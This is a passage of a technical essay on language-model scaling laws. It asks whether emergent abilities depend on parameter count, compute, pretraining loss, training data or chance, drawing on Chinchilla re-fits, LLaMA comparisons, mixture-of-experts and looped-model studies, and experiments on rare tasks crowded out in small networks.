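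Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with the exponents above. The excess loss is 2.2 − 1.69 = 0.51, and the floor is (406.4/0.51)^(1/0.34), or about 342 million parameters. The compute-optimal model for a loss of 2.2 has 3.5 billion parameters and is trained on 204 billion tokens, which takes 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The last column of the table uses a later re-fit of the same formula and compares each model with the compute-optimal one under that re-fit.

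| Parameters | Tokens needed | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to cheapest | The same, under the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | Cannot reach 2.2 | – | – | Cannot reach 2.2 |
| 400 million | 900 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 500 | Cannot reach 2.2 |
| 500 million | 44 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 31 | Cannot reach 2.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.9 × 10^21 | 2.3 | 41 |
| 3.5 billion | 204 billion | 4.3 × 10^21 | 1 | 1.1 |
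| 13 billion | 81 billion | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 70 billion | 45 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Under the published constants, every model size from about 1.1 billion to 23 billion parameters reaches the threshold with less than twice the minimum compute. This is because the loss curve touches the 45-degree compute line at the point of minimum compute and stays close to it for a long way on either side. Someone testing models in this range would see the ability appear at roughly the same compute despite a twentyfold difference in size, and would reasonably conclude that compute was the cause. Kaplan and colleagues found a similarly flat region with their older formula, in which models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most 20% more compute.

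Near the floor, the same threshold would seem to be in parameter count. Going from 1 billion parameters to 400 million cuts size by a factor of 2.5 but multiplies the compute needed by about 220. At 1 billion, a model that is 1% smaller needs about 2.8% more tokens to make up for it, and at 400 million it needs about 26% more. The 400-million-parameter model would need 900 trillion tokens, which no developer would pay for, so in practice it would never acquire the ability.

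In a third case, among the very large models with short training runs at the far right of the plane, the loss threshold would look like a threshold in the amount of training text, because no model reaches a loss of 2.2 on fewer than about 24 billion tokens.

This matters for weak supervision because developers often train small models for very long. By the token counts given earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B saw about 12,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 58 for the lowest-compute route in the example. Such models lie towards the steep end of the curve, where a few more tokens barely change the loss. If one of them can't learn from bad labels and a larger model can, the result fits a threshold in parameter count and a threshold in loss equally well.

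### How uncertain the floor is

The re-fit in the last column comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. It found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded the constants, including β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Undoing the rounding alone lowers the token count for the route that uses the least compute in the example from 204 billion to about 138 billion.

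The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They lower the minimum compute needed to reach the target loss by only a tenth, to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, with 5.6 billion parameters and 117 billion tokens. But they raise the minimum parameter count from 342 million to 819 million. A 1-billion-parameter model needs 41 times the minimum compute under the new fit, compared with 2.3 times under the old one, and a 400-million-parameter model can't reach the target loss at all.

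The middle of the loss curve is therefore much better established than its steep end. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice on how to split a compute budget, but that advice concerns the middle of the curve. The floor is uncertain even within the re-fit, because the estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03. Changing E by that much in either direction, with the other constants unchanged, puts the floor as low as about 660 million parameters or as high as about 1.04 billion.

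The formula may also be inaccurate when size and tokens are far out of balance, which is where the floor lies. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested it on two grids of training runs, one with 404 combinations of size and tokens and the other with 134. It worked well in the middle of each grid but erred by several percent where the imbalance was greatest. When they used it to predict runs with more tokens than those in the fit, the average error was 2.0% on one grid and 1.4% on the other. The formula predicts that a 400-million-parameter model with unlimited text would reach a loss only 0.027, or 1.2%, below 2.2. The figure of 500 times the compute depends on that margin, which is smaller than either average error, so it is too uncertain to treat as a forecast.

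Videau and colleagues trace the error to the assumption that size and tokens affect loss independently. In their runs, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They propose a formula with one more constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

At k = 1 this is the old formula, and their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. A model of fixed size still has a limit under this formula, since with unlimited tokens its loss approaches E + (A/N^α)^k. The floor also remains a fixed fraction of the compute-optimal size, given by the same expression as before, because k drops out too. But the fitted exponents are different, and so is the fraction:

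| Fit | Floor as a share of compute-optimal size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 10% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 15% |
| Videau and colleagues, old formula, two grids | 6% and 11% |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, same grids | 15% and 35% |

On both grids, the floor's share is two to three times as large under the more accurate formula as under the old one. Small models may therefore reach their limit sooner than the published constants suggest. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) is consistent with this. Its 47 models kept improving with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimated how much the extra tokens helped at such high ratios.

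More careful fitting may not settle where the floor is. The floor depends directly on the constant E, but none of Videau and colleagues' runs was long or large enough for the loss to level off, so their data don't determine how much of the loss is E. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a related problem in four published sets of runs. For each set, they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

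I trust the qualitative predictions but not the numbers. If an ability depends on loss, models of different sizes should acquire it at the same measured loss, and models below some size should never acquire it. Researchers can test the first prediction by measuring loss directly, without these constants.

### Models that would tell size, compute and loss apart

Suppose a family of models trained on 300 billion tokens each gains an ability at 2.5 billion parameters. The model at the threshold used 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the published formula gives it a loss of 2.20. The threshold could be any one of these three numbers. Four further models, all trained on the same text, would give different results depending on which it is:

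| Test model | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | If size matters | If compute matters | If loss matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 | 2.18 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 400 million parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.27 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| 13 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.25 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
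| 70 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^21 | 2.31 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Telling the three explanations apart takes two models. If the 1-billion-parameter model succeeds, size is not the cause. The 400-million-parameter model can then distinguish between compute and loss, because it has more training compute than the 1-billion-parameter model but a higher loss. The differences in loss are small, so the researchers would have to measure the loss rather than rely on the formula.

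The earlier comparison of PaLM and GPT-3 resembles such a test, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better on 14 tasks with fewer parameters and slightly less compute. This rules out a single threshold in size or compute that holds for every family, but not one in loss. PaLM trained on more tokens, and the published formula gives it a loss of 1.97, against 2.00 for GPT-3. The re-fit also gives PaLM the lower loss, though only by about 0.01. But the two families learned from different text, so the result fits the next explanation equally well.

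### If the content of the data matters

If the jump depends on the content of the training data, two models with the same size, tokens and compute can differ because they read different text. Each collection of text then has its own boundary on the size–token plane.

Changing the training text also changes the loss, so a difference in ability between two models of the same size doesn't rule out a loss threshold. Du and colleagues claim only that loss predicts performance when the text, tokenization and architecture are fixed. The stronger version of the data explanation predicts that two models with the same average loss can still differ in an ability.

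This is quite possible, because the average covers every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 bears on some skill, and learning the skill cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph. To test the data explanation, researchers could keep model size and token count fixed and vary only the share of text that bears on the skill. If the explanation is right, the threshold should move. The effect may also depend on size, since Huang and colleagues found that rarer tasks need larger networks.

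Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, the two models from Rahman and colleagues' study of weak supervision, were trained with about equal compute. If compute determines how well a model handles bad labels, the two should do equally well. If size determines it, the larger Llama model should do better. Llama should also do better if loss determines it, because the formula predicts that its loss would be about 0.05 lower if both models were trained on identical text. If Qwen does better instead, none of the three explanations can account for it, and the cause is more likely to be the training text or some other part of training.

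### If chance matters

If chance explains the jumps, runs that differ only in their random seed will have different results. Each point on the plane then has a probability of success, and the boundary is a band in which some runs succeed and others fail. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their small models.

Unlike a threshold in size, compute or loss, this explanation leaves open what sets the odds. Baherwani and colleagues suggested that attention heads search separately for a useful pattern, which makes a rough calculation possible. Suppose the attempts are independent, and the chance of success on each token is small and proportional to N. The probability that a run has succeeded after D tokens is then

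P = 1 − e^(−cND)

where c is a constant that depends on the task. Size and tokens appear only as the product ND, so the odds depend on compute alone. A run with a 50% chance of success would have a 75% chance with twice the tokens, or with twice the parameters. If the chance per token rises faster than N, extra parameters help more than extra tokens, and if it rises more slowly, extra tokens help more.

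Chance can produce an apparent compute threshold even if no amount of compute guarantees the ability. A single small model's failure is weak evidence that the ability requires a minimum parameter count, because another seed or a longer run might have succeeded. If there is such a minimum, every seed of a smaller model should fail, however many tokens it is trained on.

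## What happens when model size and compute are varied separately?

The first evidence came from developers who were looking for cheaper ways to train or run their models, not trying to explain emergent abilities. Some of the resulting models differed greatly in size but little in compute. Researchers later trained sets of models, holding one quantity fixed while varying another. The results are strong evidence against a fixed parameter count at which abilities emerge. Loss predicts abilities better than size or compute does, but only when the training text and architecture stay the same.

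### Equal compute, different sizes

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and nearly the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. It averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-Bench tasks, against 54.4% for Gopher.

Gopher would have scored higher than Chinchilla if scores followed parameter count, and the two would have tied if scores followed compute. Chinchilla scored higher, as loss predicts. The published formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94 and Gopher 1.99, and Chinchilla's measured loss was lower on every part of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data may have included more of these test passages.

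This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than size. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), a slightly different tokenizer and different proportions of the same data sources. Its developers trained no similar pair at smaller scales. Both models have 80 layers and Chinchilla is half as wide, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of depth.

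A year later, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) described four models that Meta had trained for unusually long, because a small model takes less compute to run after training. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests, with about a quarter of the training compute. The table below compares models trained with similar compute. The LLaMA compute figures come from the 6ND formula, and the MMLU scores come from Touvron et al. and Hoffmann et al.

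| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 25.4% |
| LLaMA | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10^22 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 53.7% |
| LLaMA | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 57.8% |
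| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| LLaMA | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 67.6% |

With about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a model with 175 billion parameters scores 43.9%, while one with 32.5 billion scores 57.8%. Compute alone therefore can't determine the score, and parameter count is an even worse predictor, since the smaller model scores higher.

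The results in the first two rows are the hardest to explain simply. PaLM 8B and LLaMA 6.7B are close in size and compute, and the published formula gives them losses within 0.01 of each other. Yet PaLM scored 25%, no better than guessing, and LLaMA scored ten points higher. The cause must be something else, such as the training text, the tokenizer, the architecture or random variation between training runs.

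Training text probably matters a good deal on this exam. Gopher beat GPT-3 by 16 points with less than twice the compute, although the formula predicts almost the same loss for both. Touvron and colleagues suggest that books may be the reason. Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were trained on up to two terabytes of books, while LLaMA was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers. This might also explain why the largest LLaMA trails Chinchilla. But PaLM 8B was trained on more books than LLaMA 6.7B and still did worse, so books can't be the only factor.

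### One curve against loss

Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text to rule out differences in training text, and used one tokenizer and one architecture. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 datasets, half in English and half in Chinese, covering trivia, common sense, reading, pronoun resolution, exams and school mathematics.

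Loss was not certain to predict the scores, because two models with the same average loss might be good at different things, or the larger one might handle unfamiliar questions better.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve for each dataset. The rank correlation between loss and score on TriviaQA was −0.996, where −1 means a lower loss always went with a higher score. Scores on eight of the datasets improved steadily from the start of training.

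The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All three models scored at chance on these until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A reading test with much the same multiple-choice format had no such plateau, so the format doesn't explain it. Du and colleagues think the plateau occurs because the four tasks are harder.

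They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each model had a complete training run. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, gradually until the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a finished short run with the same number of tokens. Scores again followed loss, regardless of the combination of model size and tokens.

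### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier researchers saw thresholds in parameter count. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, loss depends on size alone:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an extremely large model would approach with that amount of text, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the training runs. If an ability appears once loss falls below η, setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that has it:

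N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A researcher who looked only at this family would see an ability appear at a particular size, but that size depends on the number of training tokens, D, because L∞ does. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L∞ equals E + B/D^β. With their published constants and a threshold at a loss of 2.2, the ability would appear at 8.9 billion parameters in a family trained on 100 billion tokens, 2.5 billion with 300 billion tokens, 1.2 billion with a trillion, and about 620 million with 10 trillion. The threshold size would differ fourteenfold across these families only because developers trained them on different numbers of tokens.

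### How well does the loss threshold hold up?

The evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four tasks that had a plateau, so their results confirm the general link between loss and scores but don't show where scores start to rise.

Those three runs are good evidence against a threshold in size, since the largest model has 21 times the parameters of the smallest and both rose above chance at about the same loss. They are weaker evidence against a threshold in compute. By the published formula, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.2 after about 5.9, 4.7 and 10.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest of these amounts is only 2.3 times the smallest. The largest model's checkpoints are 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP apart, so the test could easily miss such a difference. These figures are only a rough guide because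 Du and colleagues trained on different text from that used to fit the formula.

The smaller runs separate loss from compute better. The 300-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion both used 9 × 10^20 FLOP, but the formula gives them losses of 2.44 and 2.34 respectively. Across runs like these, lower loss went with higher scores. Du and colleagues conclude that loss captures the effect of scaling better than size or compute does. That seems right for their models, although the clearest separation comes from tasks without a plateau.

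The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other model families, because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are and how predictable the text is. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another averages five, a model that predicts text equally well per character would have a loss of 2.2 with the first and 2.75 with the second. PaLM 8B scored at chance on MMLU, even though the published formula gives it a loss of 2.06, well below 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest comparing families on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary.

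Du and colleagues also took the loss and scores of the LLaMA models from published graphs. Most points from the four sizes again fell on one curve, but during the first tenth of its training, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing of the published curves might have caused this. Touvron and colleagues noticed that their two largest models performed similarly throughout training on WinoGrande, a test of who or what a pronoun refers to, even though scores on most other tests tracked loss. Du and colleagues' check of LLaMA covered only six tests of trivia and common sense, none of which had shown a plateau in the models they trained themselves.

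Further training can also change a model's score. A brief round of instruction fine-tuning raised the largest LLaMA model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. Pretraining loss therefore predicts what a model can do before further training, such as training on weak supervision.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for cases in which models with the same loss differ in ability. They trained models on artificial text generated from a random grammar, a simple statistical process, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities behind every sentence, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train until the models almost reached it.

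Their models learned to fill in missing tokens and had between 2 million and 730 million parameters. To measure what a model had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal representations without changing its weights, a method called linear probing. On text from the grammar, for example, the classifier had to identify a hidden part of a sentence's structure. The larger models scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher on the three kinds of text, even though their loss was almost equal to that of the smaller models.

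Factors other than size also affected scores at equal loss. Scores kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. In another test, a 235-million-parameter model was trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size, but it scored 42.3% on one grammar task, while the normal model scored 49.2%. A table of the exactly correct probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, scored only 39.7%.

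Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to "flatness", meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the random noise in training pushes a model that has reached the lowest loss towards flatter solutions. A larger network can compute the same function as any smaller one, for instance with its extra weights set to zero, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's. In the grammar experiment, a measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew beyond 9 million parameters, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove that flatness caused the gain.

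Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from the lowest possible loss, and that their own tests used prompting without any further training. The first point is a good reason not to assume gains this large in real models. A small model trained on trillions of tokens may be close to its own limit, but that limit is still well above the lowest loss the text allows. The second point is less relevant to weak supervision, which does involve further training and so is closer to Liu and colleagues' experiments than to a prompted exam. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding by Xie and others that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt despite similar loss, so model size may also matter for prompting.

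### More parameters at the same compute

With mixture-of-experts models, researchers can vary parameter count while keeping compute almost constant, because adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the number active for each token.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, first on two artificial tasks. The first task was to memorize a phone book. The largest book a model could recall with over 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. The second task was to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

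They found the same division in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Scores on factual questions depended on total parameters. On common sense and mathematics, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total parameter count, and increasing the active parameters helped more.

Jelassi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In the single-layer models they analyse, attention combines the input into a vector whose length depends on the model's width, and an expert then processes that vector. If the vector is too short to hold what the task requires, adding experts cannot recover the missing information. They prove that this happens when a model must decide whether two points in a graph are connected by a path of two steps. Adding experts does help with memorizing, because each expert can store its own share of the facts. The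 proofs cover only one layer, so deeper models might overcome the limit by working in stages.

At equal loss, the mixture-of-experts models were better than the dense models at recalling facts and about equally good at reasoning. Two models with the same average loss can therefore have different strengths. Du and colleagues did not vary the architecture in their experiments, but if they had, the average loss could have hidden such differences.

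Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a clearer divergence between loss and ability. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active per token. Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss, and TriviaQA scores rose too. On GSM8K, however, scores improved only up to a point, after which models with more experts solved fewer problems despite their lower loss. Among models with the same loss, those with more active experts per token did better at mathematics.

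GSM8K is one of the four tasks on which Du and colleagues found that scores rise once loss falls below 2.2. Lower loss can therefore mean better mathematics within one dense architecture but may not when the number of experts changes. Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, and separately took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many experts kept their disadvantage. Programming tests showed a similar pattern.

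Too little training text may be part of the reason. Mathematical accuracy peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Each additional expert leaves less text for the others, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more experts might help even with reasoning if the training set were larger.

The two studies disagree about reasoning performance at equal loss, which may partly reflect their choice of tests. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as a memorization test. Nakamura and colleagues also varied the number of experts used per token, which Jelassi and colleagues kept at two. Both studies found that factual knowledge depends on total parameters, even when compute is fixed. Active parameters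 matter more for reasoning, but they also determine the compute per token, so these experiments don't separate the effect of extra weights from that of extra arithmetic.

### More compute at the same parameter count

Looped models can help separate the effects of parameter count and compute. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, so it uses more compute without adding parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) treats looping and adding experts as complementary, since looping improves a model by using more compute at a fixed parameter count, while adding experts improves it by increasing the parameter count at fixed compute.

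Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of this extra arithmetic. All the models in their main experiment performed 20 layers' worth of computation per token. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers. The looped models had two separate layers at each end and, between them, a shared block that ran two, four or eight times. In a model that looped four times, the block's four layers provided 16 layers' worth of computation, so the model had about 41% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width.

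They trained 116 models and fitted a version of the loss formula:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once counts the parameters used once per token, N_rec counts those in the shared block, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the shared block helps compared with adding separate blocks. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, so only the amount of arithmetic would matter. If φ were 0, repeating the block would add nothing, so only the number of stored weights would matter.

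The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so running a block four times is equivalent to having 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters had about the same loss as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Parameters and compute therefore each help lower loss, and neither can fully replace the other.

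Looping also lowers the size floor. Under this formula, the 410-million-parameter model looped four times has the same limit as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, so the floor drops by almost 30%. A floor that researchers calculate for ordinary models doesn't apply to models that reuse their weights.

The value of φ depends on the method. It fell to 0.38 when training only through the later loops to save compute, and rose to 0.65 with improved connections between loops. The main runs used at most 2.15 × 10^19 FLOP, far less than was used to train GPT-3's smallest model. In one larger test, at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a model that looped four times had a loss 0.061 higher than an ordinary model's, in line with the smaller runs.

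It is still unclear whether looping helps reasoning more than it helps loss. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models had worse loss and less factual knowledge than ordinary models but matched or beat them at reasoning. In their own experiments, they found no consistent difference on mathematical problems, perhaps because all the models were too small to solve many of them.

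There is less evidence on depth in ordinary models. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Tay and others in which a deep, narrow model did better on downstream tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. This fits the earlier counting experiments, in which one-layer models failed on long problems however wide they were. But extra layers made the artificial bit task harder to learn, so depth doesn't always help. At the least, two models with the same parameter count can have different abilities because of how their parameters are arranged.

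### The falling size needed for a fixed score

The number of parameters needed to reach a given MMLU score has fallen quickly. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with 175 billion parameters in 2020, and LLaMA passed that score in 2023 with 13 billion. If parameter count determined the score, the size needed would have stayed roughly constant.

Longer training accounts for much of this. The published formula gives LLaMA 13B a loss of 2.02, against 2.00 for GPT-3, so an extra 700 billion tokens nearly made up for a thirteenth of the parameters. LLaMA still scored three points higher, probably because of better text, changes to the architecture or both. Du and colleagues attribute the result to more tokens and better data filtering.

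The model size needed to beat chance on MMLU has also fallen, by a factor of at least 1.9 and perhaps by much more. LLaMA did better than chance with 6.7 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 needed somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion.

Fine-tuning lowers the required size further. Touvron and colleagues list a score of 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. PaLM with 62 billion parameters and no such fine-tuning scored 53.7%. After fine-tuning, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA came within half a point of the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

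Some of the apparent progress may come from models having seen the test questions during training. MMLU's questions are public, and later collections of web text are more likely to contain them. Smaller models could then score well without a matching gain in ability. This can't easily explain Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, since both models were trained on the same collection of text.

A statement such as "this ability appears at 13 billion parameters" is therefore incomplete without the training text, the number of tokens, the architecture and any later training. A compute threshold needs the same details, since LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. Size may still matter, because with any given training method, a small enough model may be unable to reach the required loss. Better methods may lower the minimum size without removing it.

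## Are there things a small model cannot learn however long it trains?

There are probably things a small model cannot learn from a given mixture of training text. In experiments by two research groups, small models failed to learn rare material even after more training than larger models needed. This is the strongest evidence that parameter count matters in its own right. But the small models often succeeded when the researchers made the same material more common, so they didn't lack the capacity to learn it.

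### What more text can recover

Huang and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why this happens. They first distinguish loss that a smaller model could recover with unlimited text from loss that only a larger model can recover.

The paper argues that reducing some of the loss requires a larger model. It compares how fast loss falls as models grow, giving an exponent of 0.34 with compute-optimal training and 0.46 with unlimited text. But the two exponents should be equal under the loss formula it starts from. In the size-floor calculation, a compute-optimal model's loss above E was always 1 + α/β times its unlimited-text value, or 2.2 times with the published exponents, so both shrink at the same rate. The paper may have mixed up two sets of numbers, since 0.34 is the published α and 0.46 matches the rate at which the best model size grows with compute.

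The conclusion still holds after this correction. A model's loss with unlimited text rises as N shrinks, so whatever the exponents, a small enough model can never match the larger one. The correction changes only the cutoff size below which a match is impossible. With the paper's exponents, the cutoff as a share of the larger model's size would fall by nearly half with every tenfold increase in that size, whereas with equal exponents it stays at about a tenth. The corrected formula therefore supports the importance of parameter count among very large models more strongly than the original argument does.

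Neither version shows what the missing loss consists of. A small model could be slightly worse at predicting everything, or it could do well on most tasks and fail completely on a few. Huang and colleagues also warn that power laws may not hold all the way to unlimited training, so they treat the argument as motivation for their experiments.

### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Their first experiments use a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task requires computing certain combinations of them, called features. The network compresses the input to N numbers, where N is its width, and each task has its own output stage, which takes those N numbers as input. Because the tasks share the N numbers, they compete for them.

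A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength, meaning how much of the task's answer depends on it:

u = π × λ

Huang and colleagues prove that the network has the lowest loss when it keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining loss on a task is then the total strength of the features it dropped.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the training examples and has four features, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one.

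| Feature | Strength (λ) | Utility (u) | Smallest width that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.2 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Rare task | 1 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.05 | 0.045 | 5 |

A network of width 3 learns nothing about the rare task, although a network of width 1 trained on that task alone could solve it perfectly. The wider network learns the third feature of the common task instead, because doing so reduces the average loss more.

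As the width grows from 1 to 5, the average loss falls from 0.775 to 0.325, 0.145, 0.045 and then zero. Performance on the rare task goes from complete failure to perfect between widths 3 and 4. The ability to do a task can therefore appear suddenly at a certain size while the average loss falls without any obvious break.

The width at which the rare feature takes hold is

N_crit = the smallest N for which μ_N ≤ π_r × λ_r

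Here μ_N is the Nth-highest utility among the common features, and the right-hand side is the utility of the rare feature. In the example, μ_3 (0.18) is above 0.10 and μ_4 (0.045) is below it, so the critical width is 4.

### Learning and forgetting

This ranking describes the best possible network, but training has to find it one batch at a time. If a task appears rarely, the network has few chances to learn it, so it must retain what it learns from one appearance until the next.

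Suppose the network has already learned the common task, and a rare example tilts its weakest common feature by an angle θ towards the rare one. The average loss then changes by

(μ_N − π_r × λ_r) × sin²θ

At width 3, the tilt changes the loss by 0.08 × sin²θ. This is an increase, so further training on the mixture undoes the tilt. At width 4, the change is −0.055 × sin²θ. The loss falls, so training continues in the new direction until the rare feature has replaced the fourth common one.

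In the simplest case, a single neuron must handle two tasks. Each training step on the common task shrinks a small tilt towards the rare one by a constant factor, so about e^(−2ηG) of the tilt remains after G such steps, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 14% remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 500. Huang and colleagues simulated this with the common task appearing 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. The common task took over the neuron when there was only one, but with two neurons, each specialized in one task.

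They also prove that updates from common tasks must become weak once the network has captured nearly all the features those tasks use. The updates are at most 2√(μ_1 × δ) in size, where δ is the total utility of the common features still missing. A wide network can bring δ close to zero and still have spare capacity. This bound doesn't explain forgetting by itself, because common-task updates also vanish in a narrow network that has settled on its best solution. But in the narrow network, unlike the wide one, a rare example that disturbs the solution removes something useful for the common tasks, and their updates then pull the weights back.

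### The 32-task experiments

Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 of these tasks, whose frequencies fell as a power law. The measured losses closely matched the utility ranking. In one setting, the rarest task made up 0.25% of the examples, and only the wider networks learned it. When the researchers gave each task a single feature, the ranking predicted that the kth most common task would need a width of k, and the results matched this prediction almost perfectly.

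When tasks differed in complexity, the order in which the network learned features depended on complexity as well as frequency. The answer to a complex task depends on many features, so each one has less utility than the main feature of a simple task. In a mixture where the rarest tasks were also the most complex, the network still learned some features of the rarest task before the minor features of more common ones, as expected from their utilities.

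The standard runs lasted 100,000 steps. To check whether narrow networks were just slow to learn, the researchers extended runs at six widths, from 8 to 256, to a million steps. On tasks the network had the capacity to learn, loss was already near zero by step 100,000. On the other tasks, the network stayed about as inaccurate as guessing the average answer and showed no sign of improving.

Another experiment tested forgetting directly by removing the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then bringing it back in one batch, with enough examples to keep its overall frequency unchanged. At the longest gap, about 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rare task. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time it appeared but forgot it before it returned, while wide networks retained more and built on it. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks.

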